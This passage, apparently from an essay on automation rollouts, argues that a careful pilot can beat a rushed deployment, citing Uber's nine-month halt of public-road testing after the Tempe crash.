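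The argument is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the system is better than the people it replaces. A bad failure can also cause a longer delay than a careful pilot would. After the crash in Tempe, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, about twice as long as the retailer takes to get down to its smaller team.
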